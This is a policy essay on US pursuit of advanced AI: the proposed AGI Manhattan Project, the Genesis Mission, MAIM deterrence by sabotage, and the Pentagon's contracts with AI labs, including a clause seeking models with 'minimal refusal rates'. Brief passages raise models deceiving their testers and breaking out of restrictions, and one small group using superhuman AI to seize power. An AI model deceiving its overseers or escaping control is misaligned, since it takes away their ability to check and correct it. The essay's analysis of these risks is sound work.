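In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. Its first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". Congressional leaders appoint the Commission's twelve members, all of whom voted for the report. They made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important.

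The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give goods needed for AI development a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defense procurement. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, so a chip maker might have to make its commercial customers wait. The recommendation included no budget, lead agency or safety requirement.

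It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equaled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the definition didn't make clear what success would mean. That is a practical problem for a crash program. The Manhattan Project had a clear test of success, which it met by exploding a bomb in July 1945.

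The evidence for urgency was thin. The Commission's chapter on the subject, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes heavy Chinese state spending on chips and data centers, military uses of AI, and the 2017 national AI plan. But it also finds the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. It cites one estimate that Chinese chip makers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and the view of Alibaba's chairman that Chinese AI firms trailed by at least two years. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely searched the 793-page report and found AGI mentioned only where the Commission recommended building it. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use across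 the economy and that AGI was not their goal.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, gave a better argument for it in an interview with Axios (2025). He said Americans should assume that China could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was ahead. This argument doesn't depend on proof that China is already racing. Shortly before the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled American investors with a cheap and capable model, which made such a surprise seem plausible. However, the same reasoning would justify a crash program in any technology where a rival's work is hard to see, so choosing AGI requires a further reason.

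Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger of humans losing control of AGI. He said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to confront. His answer mostly addressed which state would own the system rather than whether any state could control it.

### What became of the recommendation

Congress has not created the program. In securitization theory's terms, the Commission made a securitizing move and its audience declined the exceptional measure. Congress could have acted differently, since the Commission's ideas sometimes become law. Kuiken, a former national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that the idea for a bill restricting Chinese biotechnology firms came from the Commission, and that the annual defense act includes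 a good deal of China policy.

The defense act for fiscal 2026 took a much milder approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In July 2025, a senator introduced a bill to make the Pentagon create a steering committee on AGI (Bill Sponsor, 2025). The compromise defense bill renamed the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and filled it with senior officers and officials (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025). The defense bill became law that December. It required the Pentagon to set up the committee by April 2026, and the committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). According to Lawfare, the members are to forecast AI development, assess what adversaries are doing,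 write policies to reduce risk, and plan for systems such as AGI, which the act doesn't define.

A committee to study AGI is much less than a program to acquire it, but the provision does give a defense body a legal duty to consider the risks of very advanced AI, which is a small instance of absorption. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, counted the provision among its policy wins. How much the duty matters will depend on the committee's report and on how much of it Congress lets the public read.

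None of the ten key recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) still calls for an AGI program, though one, on competition in advanced technology, is in a classified annex and could include a revised version of the proposal. The Commission instead asked for a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, and for rules that would let Chinese customers rent time on the most advanced American chips through the cloud but not buy them. Its argument about quantum computing is much like its earlier one about AGI. It presumes that China is racing, and probably hiding its best work, and warns that the first to succeed could gain an irreversible advantage.

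By 2026 the Commission was paying more attention to how widely China uses AI. Its staff paper *Two Loops* (2026) argued that Chinese companies' open models and the country's factories strengthen each other, because cheap models spread through industry and yield data from real machines. In August, Reuters quoted Kuiken, by then the Commission's vice chair, as saying that its most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026) on the Chinese news site 观察者网. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has chapters on data and on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counted 30 recommendations in it, mainly on AI, chips and data security.

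### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order starting the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and describes the wartime project as a basis for the department and its national laboratories. Lindsay McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that officials also compared the mission with the Apollo program.

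*Genesis Mission Seeks to Bolster Scientific Discovery, National Security, Energy Dominance* (Crossan and Franco, 2025) gives the mission's three aims in its title. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) promises to double the productivity and impact of American science. To do this, the department is building the American Science and Security Platform, which connects the laboratories' supercomputers to large collections of scientific data. Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) says these will include both proprietary and open data. Researchers will use the platform to train models on this data and, as Converge Digest reported, to run AI agents on priority problems.

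An executive order cannot appropriate money, and the mission has so far been a modestly funded program of grants, partnerships and shared computing. In December 2025 the department announced about $320 million for the first projects and agreements with 24 organizations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. In early 2026 it published a list of 26 scientific problems, in fields such as fusion, materials and the electric grid, and offered another $293 million for teams to work on them. The largest computer it has announced, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The order gave the department until August 2026 to show the platform working on at least one problem. The 2026 presidential memorandum on military and intelligence AI also refers to the mission.

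The mission uses AI to do science, while the Commission wanted the government to acquire AGI. The companies involved keep their models and continue to compete with one another. The announced funding, about $613 million, is less than the largest American cloud companies spent on capital projects in an average day of 2025. The mission works on problems that any science ministry might choose, although its security work includes nuclear weapons. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is best understood as a way of asking for money and attention. Such comparisons are common in ordinary politics and don't by themselves make an issue exceptional.

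The platform could still help a later president who wanted a real crash program. It brings together government computers, restricted data, contracts with the frontier labs, and people with security clearances, all under a department that already guards nuclear secrets.

### One project or several

The best reason for a single project is that it would end the race among American labs and could use a national lead to work on safety. Its director could pause a training run for six months without losing customers to a competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams to a race raises the chance of disaster. A single project would also give the Chinese government one counterpart to negotiate with, and a few large sites to monitor if the two governments ever agreed on limits.

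The other main argument for a single project is protection against theft. Each additional lab that holds a powerful model's weights gives spies another place to steal them, and a government can guard a site in ways that a company cannot, with background investigations, counterintelligence officers and armed guards. But a single project would also put the most valuable secrets in one place and make it a top target for foreign intelligence services. The original Manhattan Project had walls, censors and its own police, yet at least two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. It is also unclear that tight security requires a merger, because the government could impose the same standards on three or four companies and help pay for them.

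*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single merged project with several separate ones. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote it for Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. They thought a merger would probably reduce racing among Western developers, but they were less sure how it would affect the race with China. If pooling resources made the American project faster, its lead would grow and it would have less need to race, but China might speed up its own work in response and cancel the gain. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the project down, which people who fear catastrophe might welcome, although this benefit would depend on poor management by the government.

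Forethought concluded that it was "very unclear" whether centralizing AI development would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Several companies now have models of similar strength. A customer who dislikes one company's terms can go to another, an engineer who objects to an order can resign and work for a competitor, and outside researchers can compare what the labs say about their systems. None of this would be possible if one project had the only superhuman AI. The few people in charge could use it to plan, persuade, spy and write code better than anyone trying to restrain them, including Congress and the courts. They would also need far fewer human helpers than past rulers did, and helpers are often the people who refuse to go along with a seizure of power.

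Secrecy makes this worse because classifying a project's results hides them from independent researchers who might notice that a model is deceiving its testers. Supporters can correctly answer that inspectors with clearances could do this job, as they do for nuclear weapons, and that private labs already hide a great deal. But the inspectors would work for the government that wanted the project to succeed, and anyone who wanted to overrule them could always cite the need to hurry.

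Governments could also build AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines this possibility. A joint project would spread power among several states, which partly answers the objection to a national project. But it would face the obstacles that defeated the 1946 effort to put atomic energy under international control, and a project limited to Western allies might alarm China as much as an American one.

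How much a national project could speed up AI development depends largely on computing power. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), by Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, estimates what would be possible if the government pooled the country's AI computing resources and spent about 0.8% of GDP a year, the Apollo program's share at its peak, or roughly $244 billion today. By the end of 2027, the project could have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. That is some 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, a scale that the trend at the time would have reached about two years later. The chips would need more than seven gigawatts, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors, which Berg and Ho thought the government could find if it used its legal powers over industry.

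By this measure, Solstice would have about 1% of the computing power of a true crash program, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s. The estimate for the crash program describes what is physically and financially possible with strong political will, and it assumes that Taiwan keeps supplying chips. Money is the easier part to secure, since the largest American cloud companies together spent well over $244 billion on capital projects in 2025. The project would mainly concentrate chips that now serve millions of users on one purpose. It could help or harm safety. Two extra years of lead would help a good deal if the project used them to pause, but if it kept going, dangerous systems would arrive two years earlier and safety researchers would have two years less to prepare.

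### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a different argument against an AI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. They argued that the plan assumes China would do nothing while the United States built a system that could dominate China or, if the United States lost control of it, kill everyone. In their view, a state that expected either outcome would try to stop the project. A huge computing complex in the American desert would be impossible to hide, and its purpose would be obvious.

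*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to make the threat of sabotage the basis of stability. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for unilateral dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the attempt. They could begin with spying, go on to covert interference with a training run or the power supply, then to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centers. Since each state knows its rivals can do this, none should make the bid. According to the paper, great powers are already more or less in this position. It recommends that states keep it stable by making their likely responses clear in advance, building data centers far from cities, and agreeing on some form of inspection. The rest of the strategy is to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists and build up American chip manufacturing.

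The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is based entirely on national survival, yet it leads to restraint, as did the argument for limiting missile defense in 1972. Under MAIM, the risk that a state will lose control of its AI is also a reason for another state to stop it, which makes catastrophic risk part of military planning. But MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, against a rival that has not attacked, because of what the rival's AI might soon be able to do.

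Critics doubt that a state could know when to strike. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the size of a data center is a poor guide to what happens inside it, as DeepSeek's success with limited computing power had shown. Satellites cannot detect a better algorithm, so a government might miss a real breakthrough or attack over a false one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied the same year, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that states can also gather intelligence from the thousands of people labs employ, who talk, use hackable phones and computers, and can be recruited as spies. This argument is persuasive for today's companies but less so for a closed government project. Better security, which everyone in this debate recommends, would also make deterrence harder.

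Another difficulty is where to set the threshold for an attack, because ordinary AI research and a bid for dominance use the same chips and often the same code. Hendrycks and his co-authors pointed to what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own and improve very quickly. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, objected in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this threshold could be too vague, because automation increases gradually, and too late, because a rival may have only weeks to act once automation is complete. He preferred a much earlier threshold, defined by things that states can verify. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that deterrence has often worked with blurred lines, since uncertainty about what will provoke an attack can make both sides cautious, and that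 governments could clarify the lines through talks. This is true of the Cold War, but the blurred lines then mostly concerned invasions and missiles, which everyone could recognize when they came.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised the danger of escalation in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Bombing an American data center would be an attack on the United States, and the president would be under great pressure to retaliate. The attack might also fail if the weights were backed up elsewhere. Leaders who expect such a strike have reason to disperse and hide their computers, which makes the next crisis worse. MAIM's supporters reply that the incentive to sabotage exists with or without a doctrine, and that states would try covert means first. They think it is safer for governments to work out the steps now than to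 improvise them when one side believes it is about to lose everything.

I find no way to settle this from theory, since no state is known to have sabotaged a rival's training run.

### What the scientists of 1945 could change

A single government project would bring the people who understand the danger inside the state. The original Manhattan Project is a test of what they could do there. By early 1945, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where the work on plutonium had begun, had time to think about what would follow. The Franck Report, finished on June 11 by a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck, argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly because the basic science was widely known. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to catch up. It also warned that an unannounced attack on Japan would destroy the trust that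 international control required, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb to United Nations observers in a desert or on a barren island.

Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but was told Stimson was out of town and left it with his office. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note saying that the report had not considered the lives that using the bomb might save. Stimson's advisory group, the Interim Committee, had already recommended on June 1 that the bomb be used on Japan without warning. Its scientific panel, made up of Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, answered on June 16 that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The panel added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military questions, but it advised telling Britain, Russia, France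 and China about the weapon beforehand. Truman told Stalin at Potsdam only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force.

Leo Szilard had helped start the project in 1939 by drafting Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt. In a petition dated July 17, 1945, he and 69 others asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Oppenheimer would not let the petition circulate at Los Alamos. Szilard sent it through official channels, as the security rules required, and it reached General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, on about July 25. Groves held it until August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and then sent it to Stimson's office. Truman was in Germany and never saw it.

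Many other scientists shared the signers' reservations. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July, 46% favored a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use of the weapon, though the wording was loose enough that some of them may have had something like Hiroshima in mind. Another 37% wanted a demonstration without an attack, either before Japanese observers or in public, and 15% wanted the military to use the bombs in whatever way would end the war soonest. The scientists with the most access to officials largely agreed with the officials. Most of the others knew little about the state of the war in the Pacific, and in a democracy the decision did belong to the president, so the stronger complaint is that he made it without hearing their views.

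Scientists in the Manhattan Project had a great deal of influence over how it handled technical dangers. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others did the calculations and found that it could not happen, and work continued. The project had dealt with a catastrophic risk competently and in secret. It helped that the physics was simple enough to calculate and that nobody's strategy depended on the answer. Engineers on an AI project would be equally able to raise an alarm, but tests for a deceptive or uncontrollable model are much less conclusive than Bethe's calculations, and the person deciding how to act on a doubtful result would be afraid of losing the race.

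The project's scientists had far less influence over whether to continue and what to do with the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb program, and the work continued without him. Groves had wanted to intern Szilard as an enemy alien in 1942. Groves also thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four years, as the Franck committee had warned it might.

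The scientists had much more influence once the bomb project was public. In the autumn of 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington, briefed senators and reporters, and helped defeat it. The act Congress passed in 1946 put a civilian commission in charge but kept strict secrecy.

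## The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies

The Pentagon has become a customer of US AI companies, rather than the government merging them into a single project. In June and July 2025, it signed development agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all loosened their rules on military work in the preceding eighteen months.

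### How the labs opened to military work

Until January 2024, OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses of its models, according to Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The company then deleted the phrase but kept rules against using its tools to harm people or develop weapons. It said it wanted a few universal principles that users could easily remember, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help secure open-source software. By June 2025 its defense ties went much further. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* reports that OpenAI had partnered with the weapons startup Anduril on systems for stopping drones, put a former Pentagon official in charge of its national security policy, and given a post to Paul Nakasone, a former head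 of the NSA.

Anthropic made a narrower change in June 2024, letting selected government agencies use its model Claude for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence while still forbidding them to use it for designing weapons, censorship or malicious cyber operations. That November it joined with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, to offer Claude on a network cleared for secret information. Anthropic said it was bringing responsible AI to classified settings, where it would help officials quickly analyze large amounts of data. Around the same time, Dario Amodei told an interviewer that refusing all defense work made no sense to him, and that agreeing to build anything, even doomsday weapons, would be just as crazy.

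Of the four companies, Google reversed its earlier position on military work the most. In 2018 its engineers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that Google abandoned the deal after a damaging internal fight. Google then promised not to build weapons, surveillance tools that broke international norms, or any technology whose main purpose was to injure people. It withdrew these promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

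This is a more polite version of the argument about beating China. All three companies also wanted government customers, though none gave that as the reason. Government work did not yet bring in much money. In November 2024, Fortune (2024) described most of the military's generative AI work as small projects and tests.

### What the Pentagon agreed to buy

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the Pentagon's central AI programs, signed a contract with OpenAI in June 2025 and announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. According to CDAO (2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning software that carries out a series of steps instead of only answering a question. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the example of an assistant that plans a vacation and then books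 it.

Descriptions of the contracts' purpose varied by source. OpenAI, in an announcement quoted in The Washington Times, mentioned health care for service members and their families, purchasing data, and cyber defense. The Pentagon, in a notice quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025), said the prototypes would serve "both warfighting and enterprise domains". For the July agreements, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) for military command and control* (2025) listed command and control, cyber operations and uncrewed systems. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the department did not specify which missions it meant.

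The CDAO also did not fully answer when DefenseScoop asked whether and how it had vetted the four models for safety before the awards. The question was fair because xAI's chatbot Grok had produced racist and antisemitic comments after an update only days earlier. The CDAO's announcement praised frontier labs for their work on the risks of AI, but it listed this work as one of the companies' qualifications rather than as something the Pentagon was paying for.

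Each agreement was a "prototype other transaction agreement", which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a binding arrangement that lets the department pay for research and prototypes without following all the rules for ordinary contracts. This is faster, and software companies do not have to adopt the bookkeeping that the government requires of shipbuilders, but the agreements also receive less scrutiny. An expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that they are an ideal way to arrange sweetheart deals. If the department held a competition for the prototype, it can later award a production contract, which may be much larger, without another competition.

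The government could spend up to $200 million under each agreement, but a company could count on only the part that the government had obligated, or legally committed. For Anthropic, this was $1,999,998 at the time of the award, according to the contract database HigherGov. OpenAI also started with $2 million. The rest depended on whether the CDAO exercised its options.

Even the full amount, $100 million a year over two years, was small for most of the companies. OpenAI's revenue was then running at $10 billion a year, as Breaking Defense noted, so the yearly amount was about 1% of its revenue, and the initial $2 million was less than two hours' worth. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $4 billion a year, so its share was 2.5%, but the company grew so fast that the same $100 million would have been under 1% by early 2026. For Google's parent company, which took in $350 billion in 2024,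 it was 0.03%. The money could have been important only to xAI, which reportedly expected about $500 million in revenue for 2025, making the share about 20%. The contracts were also small for the Pentagon, since all four ceilings together were less than 0.1% of its yearly budget of roughly $1 trillion.

The companies were probably more interested in what might follow the awards than in the awards themselves. OpenAI and xAI used them to announce new government divisions, and xAI said it would sell to local, state and federal agencies as well as national security customers, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Google, OpenAI to Lead Development of AI Agents for Department of Defense*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in one fiscal year for nine AI firms with links to the CDAO's recent awards.

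In securitization theory's terms, these were ordinary purchases under lenient rules. Congress had authorized this kind of agreement decades earlier, and Anthropic's was open to competition, according to HigherGov. Officials spoke of threats, but they did not need emergency powers to spend $2 million. Keeping the terms secret departed further from ordinary politics than the spending did.

### The documents released in 2026

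The Intercept sued under freedom of information law, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and in September 2026 reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents. They cover the 2025 agreements with all four companies and some later amendments, but the government blacked out large parts of them. The Intercept found that the companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces.

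All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision under which the company and the department give each other information. Biddle also describes risk forecasting and tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined crisis. These terms could help with catastrophic risk. Frontier labs know more than anyone about how their models deceive testers or break out of restrictions, while the Pentagon knows more about enemy weapons programs, and each could warn the other, which would be a form of absorption. But the companies could also use the same provisions simply to tell the military what it will soon be able to buy. The Washington Times reports that OpenAI's government program offers customers a view of the company's future plans.

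The companies' engineers also work inside the military. An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated February 27, 2026 lets the company place staff in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reported that xAI had offered similar help from the beginning, with engineers in the field and staff who hold security clearances. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. She also noted that companies claiming firm limits on autonomous weapons had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems". The ambiguity of that phrase weakens her point. In contracts about AI agents, it could mean software that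 fills in forms without supervision, and the released pages do not show which meaning applies.

The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the February amendment. Biddle found no such section in the documents for Google or xAI, but one may exist, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

The most disputed passage comes from a version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the passage called for the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they rarely decline to help with a request. OpenAI appears to agree to the contents of P00003 in a separate document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026.

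OpenAI says the page is an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the department agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase is in no active contract with the company. However, The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and nothing in the release marks this one as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not final and promised the correct document without giving a date. The contract that OpenAI signed on February 27 has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

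OpenAI probably did reject the phrase. Its denial is specific, and a false denial would be reckless while a court could still order the release of the contract. But nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for the phrase, and outsiders cannot see what wording replaced it.

The request for "minimal refusal rates" could be reasonable or alarming, depending on which refusals the department meant. A model trained for the public may decline to discuss nerve agents with an army doctor or to summarize a terrorist manual for an analyst, and the military has good reason to want those refusals removed. In June 2025, Anthropic advertised its Claude Gov models as refusing less when handling classified material. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase likely meant "little or no safeguards". Refusals are among the main ways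 developers keep a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. A version without them would be more dangerous in the hands of a disloyal employee, and far more so if a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group stole it. A contract could ask for fewer refusals on ordinary military subjects while keeping these protections, but the department's wording doesn't specify which refusals to reduce.

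### What the military uses now

The largest result of the contracts so far is GenAI.mil, a website the Pentagon launched in December 2025 to give its more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini was the only one of the four companies' models on the site until August 31, 2026, when approved versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined it. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had needed months of security testing. The models on the site may handle sensitive but not classified information. Anthropic's Claude was also supposed to join, but the company's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons ended that plan.

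*The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) traces the site's rapid growth from launch to June 2026. In September, Pentagon officials reported more than two million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) puts the number of heavy users at about a quarter of that. Much of the use is for office work, such as planning documents, logistics and travel forms. Officials also boasted of using the site to write reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). Those reports help Congress oversee the department, so an uncaught error in one matters more than an error in a travel form.

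Access to classified networks is a separate issue and matters more for the use of force. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) reported that at the start of 2026 Anthropic was the only one of the four companies whose model worked on these networks, thanks to its partnership with Palantir. xAI and OpenAI reached their own agreements in February. In late April Google accepted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, regardless of the company's usage policy. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google's contract was more permissive than OpenAI's.

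On May 1 the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements for classified networks. DW named seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and SpaceX, which had by then merged with xAI, while DefenseScoop (2026) counted eight. Anthropic was not among them. One company said its contract required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*, but the public does not know which situations. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

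By the autumn of 2026 the department was also arguing against slowing AI down. Graham reported that Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said of calls for a slowdown that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Stanley was treating a proposal about a shared danger as a concession to an enemy, and if that view guides policy, it is a case of displacement. On November 18 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The announcement, reprinted in Soldier Systems Daily (2026), gives the office's mission as "decisive military superiority across every domain".

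### Who has influence over whom

A company that worries about catastrophic risk can make a reasonable case for signing such contracts. It can negotiate limits, adjust the model's safeguards, learn where the model fails, and explain those failures to officers who might otherwise trust the model too much. If it stays out, the military will buy from a supplier that cares less about the risk. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic had built special safeguards for its defense work, including engineers who worked alongside the customer and separate software to monitor the model's use. OpenAI says its signed agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. If its account of the "minimal refusal rates" clause is true, OpenAI also persuaded the Pentagon to drop a demand.

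But the military may instead be gaining influence over the companies. Anthropic had more leverage when Claude was the only one of the four companies' models on classified networks, because the Pentagon had no alternative. The Pentagon has since moved to avoid depending on a single supplier again. A War Department official told Vincent that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock", which is sensible purchasing but also means that no single company can hold out for stricter terms. The department also wants the right to modify AI systems with or without the contractor's help, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. It can also punish companies, and Axios reported that its treatment of Anthropic in 2026 was useful for setting the tone with the other three labs. The small size of the contracts is weak evidence either way, because a company that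 could easily give up $100 million a year might still fear losing the government's goodwill.

Some people think the military should have more influence than its AI suppliers, because elected officials and their appointees, unlike company executives, answer to voters for how the country fights. Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to decide matters of warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". A general also cannot plan an operation around software whose maker may object halfway through. This argument is strong where laws and inspectors constrain the generals, but in April 2026 Congress was far from passing any rules for military AI, according to Axios. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), calls the result "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits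 questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, says that minimal transparency has shielded the military's use of AI from public and congressional scrutiny. If contracts are the only rules and suppliers have no influence, the Pentagon writes the rules for itself.

Successive drafts of the contracts would be the most useful evidence of whether the Pentagon is influencing the companies or the reverse, because they would show who proposed each limit and which limits survived. The blacked-out paragraph in OpenAI's February contract is an obvious place to start. Researchers with clearances could also test the civilian and military versions of a model with the same dangerous requests. If the military version answers more questions about artillery but refuses just as often to help design a pathogen, the company has kept the safeguard that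 matters most for catastrophic risk.

A documented case in which a company discovered a forbidden use and the military then stopped it would be even stronger evidence. But companies can't easily see how their models are used on classified networks. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. A supplier that cannot answer such a question has little means of enforcing its terms.

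## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic could not monitor how the military used Claude, but it insisted on two limits. The Pentagon could not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both limits. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. Such a designation is a legal finding that a vendor's product endangers national security systems, and it excludes the vendor from defense work. By late September one federal court had thrown out the first designation as retaliation, and another had upheld the second.

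### From a contract term to an ultimatum

Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The two limits had applied throughout, and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a danger. While they were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month vetting.

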